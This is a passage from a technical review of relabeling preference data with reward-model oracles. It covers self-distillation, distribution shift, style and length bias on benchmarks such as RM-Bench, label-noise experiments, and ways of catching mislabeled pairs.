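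They also analyzed classification with cross-entropy, under strong simplifying assumptions. For one setting of the penalty, they proved that if between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong, the student classifies everything correctly while the teacher gets every mislabeled example wrong. The teacher's probabilities for those examples favor the wrong class, but less strongly than the labels do, and the student's second round of smoothing shifts them to the correct class. When few enough labels are wrong, the teacher already classifies everything correctly, so the student can't improve on it.

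Das and Sanghavi's image experiments followed the same pattern. Training only on the teacher's predictions didn't help when the labels were clean, but it helped more as they corrupted more of the labels. They also proved that in some cases even the best self-distillation does no better than training the original model with a well-chosen penalty.

These results don't contradict Dao and colleagues' analysis, because their formula is an upper limit on the student's error. A teacher trained on the same data as its student can do better than the limit suggests, and they list the success of self-distillation as an open question for their theory. In Das and his coauthors' work, the teacher helps when a penalty or early stopping keeps it from fitting the noise, and when the noise consists of random mistakes about a clear right answer.

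Preference data often don't meet the last condition. When 70% of people prefer one response, the other 30% are usually not making a mistake. Retraining on a predicted hard label would turn the 0.7 into a 1 and so overstate the preference. Smoothing also can't remove a consistent bias, such as one the oracle may have learned from ArmoRM.

### Tests on reward models

Self-training methods for reward models often avoid this problem by labeling pairs that have no recorded label. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) starts with a model trained on labeled pairs, uses it to label new ones, and keeps only the confident predictions for the next round of training. According to the paper, training on all the predictions would produce a model no better than the first. *GRAM-R²* (2025) also labels new batches of pairs, and it filters out unreliable labels and poor written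 justifications because errors could otherwise spread from round to round.

*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model that writes a critique before it chooses a response. The method builds its training labels from choices that stay consistent and rewards critiques that agree with one another. Consistency can filter out random errors, but not a systematic bias such as always favoring the longer response.

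*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, resets the reward model to random values before each round, so the model can't carry over a close fit to earlier labels. A calibration step, fitted only on pairs with recorded labels, then converts the model's scores into labels for new pairs. But the reward model has trained on those same recorded pairs, so any memorization within a round could make the new labels too confident. Calibrating on held-out pairs would remove this risk.

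*GRAM* (2025) reports that label smoothing was critical in training its reward models, although earlier experience with language models had been discouraging. Label smoothing moves every hard label toward the middle by the same amount, for example from 1 to 0.9. It needs no oracle, so it is a useful baseline for relabeling. If an oracle's soft labels do no better than uniformly smoothed ones, the benefit comes from lower confidence, not from what the oracle has learned about which pairs people dispute. Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests this, since shuffling the strengths among pairs barely changed their students' accuracy.

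## How oracles mislabel data unlike their training data

An oracle can return a memorized label only for a pair it has trained on. It scores any other pair using general patterns in its training data, such as longer or tidier responses tending to win. On text where such a pattern no longer holds, the oracle repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake.

### Four kinds of shift

A labeled pair comes about in three steps: someone writes a prompt, models write two responses, and someone judges them. Its probability is therefore a product of three parts:

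P(x, y1, y2, z) = P(x) · P(y1, y2 | x) · P(z | x, y1, y2).

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) factor preference data into prompts, responses and judgments, and let the prompts and judgments change between training and use. They hold the responses fixed because the responses in an existing dataset don't change. When an oracle labels text from a new model, the responses change too.

A scorer may have to judge responses to new kinds of prompt. For example, one trained on summaries of Reddit posts may be used on summaries of news articles. A feature that signals quality for one kind of prompt can be irrelevant or even harmful for another. Extra detail usually improves the answer to an open question, but it makes the answer too long when the prompt asks for exactly ten words.

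An oracle can mislabel responses that come from a different or stronger model than those in its training data. Suppose most training pairs compare a strong model's response with a weak model's. Polish then predicts the winner, because the strong model both writes better prose and gets more facts right. If a strong model wrote both responses in a new pair, the wrong answer is as polished as the right one, and an oracle that relied on polish can't tell which is right. The Skywork developers suspected a shift of this kind when they adjusted ArmoRM's scores.

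The style of responses can also change while their content stays the same. If an editor cuts a correct answer to one plain sentence but keeps the headings and bullet points in a wrong answer, a scorer that learned to reward formatting will give the wrong answer a higher score.

An oracle can mislabel even familiar text if the standard for judging it has changed. Le and colleagues report that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, which rates responses on responsible-AI criteria. An oracle that learned from the helpfulness data to favor length would often be wrong by RAIL's standard. The two datasets also have different prompts and responses, so the change of standard may not explain the whole difference. Where the change of standard does cause errors, training on more text of the same kind won't help unless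 the labels come from people who apply the new standard.

### Why the scores give no warning

The last layer of a reward model multiplies the network's internal representation of the text, h, by a list of learned weights, w, and adds up the results:

r = w · h(x, y).

A reward model gives a score to any text, including gibberish. Training constrains the scores only on the training pairs, and the output doesn't show whether a text is unlike them. A score difference of 3 becomes a probability of 0.95 whether the training data contained thousands of similar pairs or none.

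The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model was right on 72.3% of pairs when both prompts and responses resembled its training data. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% after the experimenters replaced some of the words in the responses with random ones. A stronger language model wouldn't write random words, so the experiment shows that the reward model is sensitive to unfamiliar text, but not how large its errors would be in practice.

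Fluent text can also mislead a reward model. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct explanation, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is, without fixing the error, raised the score to 4.66.

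A hard label would mark the long wrong answer as the winner. A soft label without temperature scaling would give it a probability of about 0.54, which still favors the wrong answer but does little harm because the score gap here is small. Developers can't count on a small gap, since the 2024 oracle's score gaps were no better than chance at finding the pairs that divided annotators.

### One oracle on seven benchmarks

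The oracle from the 2024 relabeling study, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, has an unusually complete set of benchmark results. In 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared it with other scorers on RewardBench and six newer benchmarks. The last column of the table shows Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from their second series.

| Benchmark | What the scorer has to do | 2024 oracle | GPT-4o | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
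|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning | 94.3 | 86.7 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly, pick the best of four responses | 75.3 | 64.9 | 84.1 |
| RMB | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness, partly by picking the best of several responses | 69.4 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Prefer the correct response whatever its style | 67.6 | 73.1 | 92.8 |
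| JudgeBench | Find the factually or logically correct response in difficult pairs | 66.5 | 59.8 | 80.0 |
| PPE Preference | Match people's votes | 63.6 | 67.7 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | Tell correct from incorrect answers to questions with checkable answers | 61.9 | 67.1 | 83.4 |

The oracle beats GPT-4o by almost eight points on RewardBench but scores below it on four of the other six benchmarks. RewardBench may be unusually close to the oracle's training data. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that RewardBench scores are near the maximum and that the benchmark's design favors reward models trained on GPT-4-generated preferences. GPT-4 labeled part of the Skywork data directly, and GPT models also labeled much of ArmoRM's training data.

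However, a low score doesn't prove that the data are out of distribution. Scores on the two benchmarks also aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gives 25% on RewardBench 2, which has four responses per prompt, and 50% on RM-Bench, which compares two. The oracle's 75.3 on RewardBench 2 is therefore further above chance than its 67.6 on RM-Bench.

Some of the questions are simply harder. PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts from tests such as MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, with 32 responses each, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). A scorer that can't work out the answer to a graduate-level science question has to guess, however familiar the wording is. Much of the difficulty of JudgeBench also lies in the reasoning. GPT-4o scores 59.8 on it, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scores 86.2 at its highest setting.

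PPE Preference has a different maximum score because its 16,038 pairs record real votes, and people disagree. If p is the share of people who prefer the first response, an oracle that always picks the majority's choice matches a single vote with probability max(p, 1 − p). For example, if 70% of people preferred the same response in each pair, a perfect oracle would score 70%.

The newer 8-billion-parameter model scores 77.3 on those votes and 83.4 on PPE Correctness, so neither disagreement nor difficulty can explain all of the 2024 oracle's shortfall. But the newer model was trained on 26 million pairs, and more of the benchmark text may resemble its training data. Its lead could come from better labels, wider coverage or both, so the difference between the two models doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift alone.

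The oracle's accuracy on RewardBench 2 varies widely between kinds of prompt. It scores 96.9 on safety but 37.5 on precise instruction following, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, scores 54.4. A developer who used this oracle to relabel prompts with strict formatting rules would get far worse labels than they would expect from its average score.

### The cost of a preference for style

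RM-Bench separates style from difficulty better than the other benchmarks because it tests the same content in several styles. Liu, Yao and colleagues collected 1,327 prompts about chat, math, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For chat, the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For math and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used reference answers or automatic tests to find a correct one and an incorrect one.

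They then had GPT-4o write three versions of every response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Each prompt gives nine pairings of a correct response with an incorrect one. In the three normal pairings, both responses have the same style. In the three easy ones, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the three hard ones, the incorrect response does.

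The 2024 oracle was right on 88.9% of easy pairs, 71.9% of normal pairs and 42.1% of hard pairs. The questions and the errors in the responses are the same in all three groups, so style accounts for almost all of the 47-point difference between easy and hard pairs. The oracle did worse than chance on hard pairs, so reversing all its labels on a dataset of such pairs would make them more accurate.

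This result also depends on correctness being the benchmark's only standard. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones, so they leave things out. Some readers might prefer a full explanation with one small error to a correct sentence that explains little. That preference is hard to justify for math or coding answers, where an error usually makes the response useless.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on the same Skywork data. It scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4 on the three groups, almost the same as the oracle. A model a third of the oracle's size, trained by a different team, developed the same bias, so the data is the likely cause. Wang et al. cite earlier research that found the longer response wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong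 preference for length.

In the training data, length helps predict the preferred response, so a reward model can lower its loss by using it. This causes errors on pairs where length favors the worse response. On hard pairs, the 9-billion-parameter model was right only 21% of the time in math and 30% in chat, but 97% of the time when the correct response was to refuse a harmful request. A refusal looks very different from a harmful answer, so the model doesn't need to rely on length. A wrong step in a proof is harder to detect, so style has more influence on the score.

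Wang, Donoway and Murfet then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training pairs. For each pair, they estimated how extra weight on it would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard groups. They then trained a new model using weights chosen to make it worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the winner and loser in those pairs.

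| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork pairs, equal weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork pairs, new weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

Accuracy rose by 14 points on hard pairs and fell by 14 on easy pairs. The model relied less on style but did not get better at recognizing correct answers, as the normal pairs show. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the result, so the gain might be smaller on other text with misleading style.

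Length is sometimes a legitimate clue, too. When a harmless question sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal. The new weights reduced accuracy on the easy pairs of this kind from 96% to 52%. An oracle corrected this way could give a dataset many labels that favor needless refusals.

### Moving a scorer to another dataset

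In their 2026 study of small teachers, Le and colleagues also tested how well reward models transfer between six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on only one dataset, then tested it on that dataset's held-out pairs and on the other two datasets in the same category. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

The datasets share categories but differ in length and labeling. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and preferred responses 389 in HelpSteer3, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. People compared two responses in the Anthropic data and gave graded preferences in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback.

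The small teachers are the closest equivalent to an oracle. Averaging Le and colleagues' results over both model families gives these accuracies:

| Category | Test pairs from the training dataset | Test pairs from the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73.7% | 63.3% |
| Harmlessness | 82.4% | 79.6% |

The worst case was a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. It was right on 74% of HelpSteer3's test pairs but only 53% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, barely better than guessing. A model of the same size trained on the Anthropic data was right on 69% of the Anthropic pairs. Relabeling those pairs with the HelpSteer3 model would have replaced most of the information in their labels with noise.

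Larger models had the same problem. Even with recorded labels, they scored an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on the dataset used for the test, so correct labels only partly make up for training on a different dataset.

Unfamiliar data didn't always reduce accuracy, though. The Llama teacher trained on RAIL correctly labeled 93.6% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness dataset, while the teacher trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself correctly labeled 85.9%, even though it had 13,437 training pairs and the RAIL teacher had only 3,931. Perhaps RAIL's labels teach a clearer rule about what is harmful. A developer choosing an oracle should test the candidates on the data to be relabeled rather than assume that the one trained on the most similar data is best.

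Le and colleagues also tested a remedy called ANCHOR, which penalizes a model during training if its internal representations of the responses move far from those of the original language model. This is meant to preserve general knowledge that training on a single dataset might erase. ANCHOR reduced the students' average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. But it lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8% on one difficult transfer, from HelpSteer3 to the Anthropic data with Qwen models.

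The prompts, responses and standards all change at once, so this design can't show which change causes the labeling errors. Separating their effects would take experiments that change one at a time.

### Implicit and explicit scorers

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit scorers that DPO produces. An implicit scorer rates a response by how much more probable the trained policy makes it than the starting model does. Some developers used these scores to label new pairs, which saved them from training a separate reward model.

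In the main comparison, the researchers trained both kinds of scorer on one of three preference datasets and tested them on five others. The two were about equal on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit scorer was ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit scorer was ahead in 95% of comparisons, and the implicit scorers' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

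Two further tests each changed one part of the data. The first changed the prompts. Scorers trained on summaries of Reddit posts were tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and the same labelers had judged both sets of summaries. The second test kept UltraFeedback's prompts but changed the responses. Two versions of Llama 3 8B wrote new answers, and GPT-4 chose the better ones. The explicit scorers did better in both tests.

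Liu, Yao and colleagues found the opposite on RM-Bench. They compared Tulu 2.5 models trained on the same four preference datasets, and the DPO scorers beat the explicit ones on all four, by 2 to 5 points. But the DPO scorers lost all four comparisons when the starting model's log-probabilities were not subtracted. Subtracting them may cancel some of the credit a text gets just for being typical of what language models write, which would help when style is misleading.

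The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one study tested transfer between datasets, the other tested resistance to being swayed by style, and they used models of different sizes. Together they rule out a general claim that one kind of scorer handles unfamiliar data better. The question has become less pressing because explicit reward models trained on much larger datasets have since improved by far more than the few points that separated the two methods.

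### Labeling a policy while it changes

Repeated labeling also produces data unlike the oracle's training data, because the oracle's labels change the policy that writes the responses. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the oracle scores them, and developers train the policy to prefer the high-scoring ones. The improved policy then writes the next batch, which the unchanged oracle scores.

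A standard result shows how this amplifies errors. If training maximizes the average score minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting policy, the best possible new policy satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability · exp(score / β).

An oracle might score one of two equally good responses 0.5 too high. If the two are equally likely at first, one round of training with β = 0.5 makes the overrated response e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, the ratio grows to 7.4 after two rounds and 20 after three. The overrated response's share rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%.

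Actual training doesn't reach this optimum, and keeping the penalty tied to the original model would hold the ratio at 2.7. In either case, responses that the oracle overrates still become more common, and many are of types that were rare in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as a distribution shift in which optimization leads the reward model to score responses in regions where few labels constrain its scores.

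The comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. Its weak responses disappear, and the oracle has to choose between good responses that are all fluent and well organized, so fluency and organization no longer help it identify the better one.

Lin, Seto and colleagues tried two rounds of this with a small Gemma model. They measured how often the policy's responses beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, correcting for response length.

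| Scorer that labeled the new responses | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The scorer that transferred better produced the better policy. The second round added almost nothing with either scorer, as one would expect if the labels were getting worse. But the two-billion-parameter policy may also have had little room left to improve, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

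*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a related result for judges that write their verdicts as text. A judge trained for 250 steps, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version that was more accurate on data like its training data. The paper hypothesizes that the later judge was less reliable on the policy's new responses. It compared the policies using a gold reward model, which can also become less reliable as the responses change. In one run, 94% of the best-scoring policy's responses had the same opening line, so the scorers were judging a very narrow kind of text.

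Drift doesn't always make a scorer fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps, using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The judge had been calibrated only on other answers. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, which was measured with an answer key withheld from the judge. So on average, the judge never overrated the policy's answers. This is good evidence for short runs on questions with definite answers. Matters of taste have no answer key, so drift there is harder to prevent and notice.

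Developers can avoid asking an oracle which response is better by choosing the preference label before generating the second response. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write one response and then a deliberately better or worse version of it. This reduces labeling errors but introduces a distribution shift, because an edited response differs from what the model would normally write. Their analysis shows that the benefit outweighs the shift if the edited responses stay close enough to normal ones. Reward models trained on their pairs outperformed those trained on pairs that a language model had labeled afterward.

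### How far newer scorers have closed the gap

Newer scorers do much better on the benchmarks where the 2024 oracle did poorly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has less than a third as many parameters as the oracle, yet it scores 86.5 on RM-Bench's hard pairs, compared with the oracle's 42.1. It scores 97.0 on easy pairs, so misleading style lowers its accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 47 for the oracle. On precise instruction following, it scores 66.2, compared with the oracle's 37.5.

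The training data explain much of this, but not all, since weaker models trained on good data were still sensitive to style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained another model, based on Qwen3-8B, on the same 26 million pairs. It scored 70.1 on the hard pairs, 16 points lower than the Llama version. The smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.8.

Progress on the same tests has been slower since then. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared a new method with Skywork-Reward-V2 on three benchmarks. The method has a general language model apply evaluation criteria suited to each task.

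| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 84.1 |

The newer method led by less than a point on average, and a larger base model helped only on JudgeBench, where reasoning matters most.

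High scores on these benchmarks don't mean that a scorer can handle every shift. Training on broader data is a practical solution when the text to be labeled falls within the range of that data. But Skywork-Reward-V2 dates from July 2025, so it can't have trained on responses from any model released since, and a developer who uses it to label a current model's output is relying on it to extrapolate. The usual benchmarks also miss some kinds of error. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) argues that a higher rank on them doesn't guarantee less social bias.

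A change in what counts as a better response is the hardest shift to fix with more data. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well 24 reward model configurations, including both generations of Skywork scorers, generalize across diverse preferences. If one group of users wants brief answers and another wants thorough ones, a scorer that gives each response a single number without information about the user will mislabel pairs for at least one group.

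## How wrong labels affect the student, and how they are caught

Mislabeled pairs affect the student differently depending on how many there are and whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes mostly weaken the student's preferences, while mistakes that follow a feature of the text, such as its length, teach the student to reward that feature.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose every pair has one correct and one incorrect response, and 90% of people prefer the correct one whatever its length. The correct response is the longer one in half the pairs. A simple student scores each response by adding *a* points if it is correct and *b* points if it is the longer of the two. With enough votes, it learns *a* = 2.20 and *b* = 0, because sigmoid(2.20) is 0.90.

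If random errors reverse a share ε of the labels, the share that favors the correct response becomes

(1 − ε) · 0.9 + ε · 0.1.

For ε = 0.2, this is 0.74, and the student learns a = 1.05. Its score gaps shrink by about half, but it still ranks every pair correctly, as it would for any ε below one half.

A length-biased oracle could make the same number of errors, all on pairs where the correct response is shorter. It would mislabel 40% of those pairs, and only 58% of their labels would favor the correct response. Fitting the labels requires a + b = 2.20 and a − b = 0.32, so the student learns a = 1.26 and b = 0.94. Given two equally correct responses, it predicts that the longer one wins 72% of the time.

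| Errors in the labels | Points for being correct | Points for being longer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 0 |
| 20%, at random | 1.05 | 0 |
| 20%, all where the correct response is shorter | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| 30%, at random | 0.66 | 0 |
| 30%, all where the correct response is shorter | 0.94 | 1.26 |

In the last row, the student scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

More data helps only with random errors. When preferences are close to even, a student needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to learn them as well as it would without these errors, or 2.8 times as many for ε = 0.2. With systematic errors, a larger dataset only makes the student's estimate of b more precise. Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their small starting dataset did not produce a better model. This is consistent with systematic errors, but the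 extra pairs may also have added little new information.

### What happens when researchers corrupt labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by adding them to a dataset. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, did this after an experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people compared AI responses and explained their choices. On 200 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked, and 91% of the time they did not object. This suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary dataset records the original click.

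Wu then reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two kinds of reward model. DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, lost half of its average score gap when about 16% of the labels were reversed. Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion, lost half at about 33%. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%.

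The DeBERTa result is close to what the formula above predicts. A student that fits the label shares exactly loses half its score gap when 19% of labels are wrong for pairs with a true share of 0.9, and when 25% are wrong for pairs near 0.5. Gemma's figure is higher, which the formula doesn't explain.

The changes in ranking are more worrying than the halved gap, which Wu describes as damage that accuracy does not show. If all the gaps shrink by the same factor, the ranking stays the same and a temperature can restore the scale. But with 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although its accuracy barely fell. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

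In another test, each DeBERTa or Gemma model picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and a model trained on the original labels judged the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. But every model's own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of responses it could choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement even with a useless reward model.

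Random errors also raised the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Length is easy to learn, so models may still pick it up when noise hides subtler signs of quality. Liu and colleagues similarly noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences made reward models rely on surface patterns such as formatting, though they did not study this closely.

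The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu separately tried reversing the 30% of labels on the clearest pairs, which had the largest score gaps, and the 30% on the closest pairs, which had the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, but reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. With the close pairs reversed, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were reversed at random. This is a concern for relabeling because an oracle is likely to make many of its mistakes on close pairs.

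### Errors of grade and errors of direction

Afsharrad and colleagues trained their learned-boundaries model on versions of HelpSteer2 with corrupted labels. The dataset's labels run from −3 to 3. In some versions they moved a label up or down by one grade, with equal probability, and in others they replaced it with a grade drawn at random from all seven. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, where the model trained on clean labels scored 84.3%.

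| Share of labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade did no measurable harm. Such a move can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it can't reverse a preference, so the errors are almost entirely in the grade. A random replacement picks the wrong response in three of seven cases, so replacing half the labels at random reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties.

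The one-grade moves were equally likely to go up or down, so the errors mostly cancel out over many pairs. The paper calls these moves systematic and says the learned boundaries absorb them, but a systematic error would move labels consistently in one direction, for example one grade toward the longer response. Many slight preferences for shorter responses would then become ties, and many ties would become slight preferences for longer ones. The experiment doesn't show whether learned boundaries could absorb an error of that kind.

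Neither study reproduced an oracle's errors. Their random label changes were unrelated to the responses' content, and even Wu's targeted reversals depended only on the size of the score gap. An oracle's errors are a fixed function of the text. On RM-Bench, for example, the 2024 oracle was usually right when style favored the correct response and did worse than chance when style favored the incorrect one. A student's tolerance for 20% random errors is therefore weak evidence of how well it would learn from an oracle that is wrong 20% of the time.

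### Modeling errors that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the probability of a reversed label vary from pair to pair. In their model, a person first forms a preference, and then a distraction or other outside cause may reverse the label. If p is the probability that the recorded winner is truly preferred and ε is the probability of a reversal for this pair, then

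P(recorded label) = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p).

A small classifier estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the policy's implied scores for them. Training alternates between this classifier and the policy.

The estimate of ε changes how strongly each pair affects the policy. Standard DPO pushes with a strength of 1 − p, so it reacts most to labels the policy finds unlikely. In the new method, the strength is

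(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε) · p / [(1 − 2ε) · p + ε].

For a label with p = 0.2, the push is 0.80 when ε is 0 and about 0.17 when ε is 0.3. When ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect. When ε is 0.7, the push is about −0.10, so training moves slightly toward the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues prove that with the correct values of ε, this loss has the same best solution as training on clean labels. They also prove that the classifier finds the correct parameters if the policy's preferences are already accurate. Each proof assumes what the other is meant to establish. If 58% of the labels on similar pairs favor one response, the labels alone can't distinguish a divided population, with p = 0.58 and no errors, from a 90% preference with 40% of the labels reversed.

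The classifier would also miss a simple length bias. It uses the average length of the responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which response is longer. It can therefore learn that pairs with very unequal lengths are often mislabeled, but not that a label is suspect when it favors the longer response and probably right when it favors the shorter one.

### Comparing several scorers

The least expensive way to find bad labels is to compare them with the scores of additional reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing the order of the data each time. For each pair, they averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The average contradicted the recorded label on about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained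 on those labels.

One such pair has the prompt "How do you study for a test efficiently?" The recorded winner is "That's a tough one," and the loser is a paragraph of sensible advice. The ten models scored the winner 5.86 points lower than the loser on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.75, so they consistently ranked the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs into groups of 500 by score gap, which is the score of the response originally labeled as better minus the score of the other. The original label matched GPT-4's choice for 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the group with gaps near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. A reward model trained only on the 20% of training pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than chance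 on validation data.

The researchers apply the sigmoid to the average gap to make new labels. For the question about studying, this changes the label from 1 to 0.003. They report more stable training and better-aligned policies. But all ten models learned from the same pairs, so averaging over shuffled data can reduce random training errors but not a bias in the labels. If most annotators preferred longer answers, all ten models would probably score longer answers higher too. GPT-4's judgments could match the wrong labels, since it may also rate longer or more polished text higher.

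The spread of the ten scores is therefore a poor way to detect mistakes that the models share. The models agreed closely on most pairs, and the widest disagreements mainly involved strong preferences. Disagreement on a pair shows that at least one model is unreliable there, but models can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that filters the data while training two reward models side by side. From each batch, each model selects the pairs whose recorded labels it rates most likely to be correct, and the other model trains on those. This exchange guards against confirmation bias, in which a model keeps only the data that agree with its existing predictions. Training moves from easy to harder pairs to keep the two models at a similar level.

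With 40% of the training labels reversed at random, this method reached an average accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 63.4% for standard training. With the original labels, it raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.9%, perhaps because some of those labels were already wrong. The other corruption tests also used random errors. Both models learn from the same dataset, so if it teaches them to favor long answers, both will leave out a correct label that favors a short one.

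### Keeping only the pairs that agree

A developer with one oracle and a labeled dataset can keep only the pairs where the oracle agrees with the existing label. If the oracle and the existing labels are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. The filter keeps 68% of the pairs, and 94% of the labels it keeps are correct.

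That calculation fails if the oracle and the labels make the same mistakes. Suppose each is still right 80% of the time, but they are wrong together on 15% of pairs. They now agree on 90% of the data, and only 83% of those labels are correct. The agreement rate is higher because they share more errors. An oracle trained on the labels it checks is likely to share their mistakes, and two oracles trained on the same data are likely to share each other's. That would explain why the two older Skywork models that Liu and colleagues tested were no better together at deciding which labels to keep or reverse than the stronger model was alone.

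Agreement filtering can also bias a dataset while making its labels more accurate. In the example where people prefer the correct response 90% of the time whatever its length, the longer response wins exactly half the pairs in the human votes. Suppose an oracle that filters these votes is always right when the correct response is longer but wrong on 40% of the pairs where the correct response is shorter. If the oracle's errors are unrelated to the minority votes, 74% of the pairs remain, and 97% of their labels favor the correct response. But the longer response now wins 64% of the remaining pairs, because the filter has removed many pairs in which the correct response was shorter. Reward models have learned a strong preference for length from an imbalance about this large.

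### Asking for a real label

Another option is to find and relabel the pairs on which the oracle is least trustworthy. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues) does this with an energy-based score meant to detect examples unlike the reward model's training data. When it finds one, the method requests feedback from a trusted source and uses the new label to improve both the reward model and the policy. The paper reports better responses on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and better judgments on RewardBench.

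This spends the labeling budget on unfamiliar text, where a reward model's scores alone don't show that they may be wrong. But it can't catch errors on familiar text. An oracle that learned to favor length from ordinary chat data will do the same on more of that data, and those pairs won't look unusual. To find such errors, developers would also need to request labels for a random sample of familiar pairs.

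### Training against the worst case

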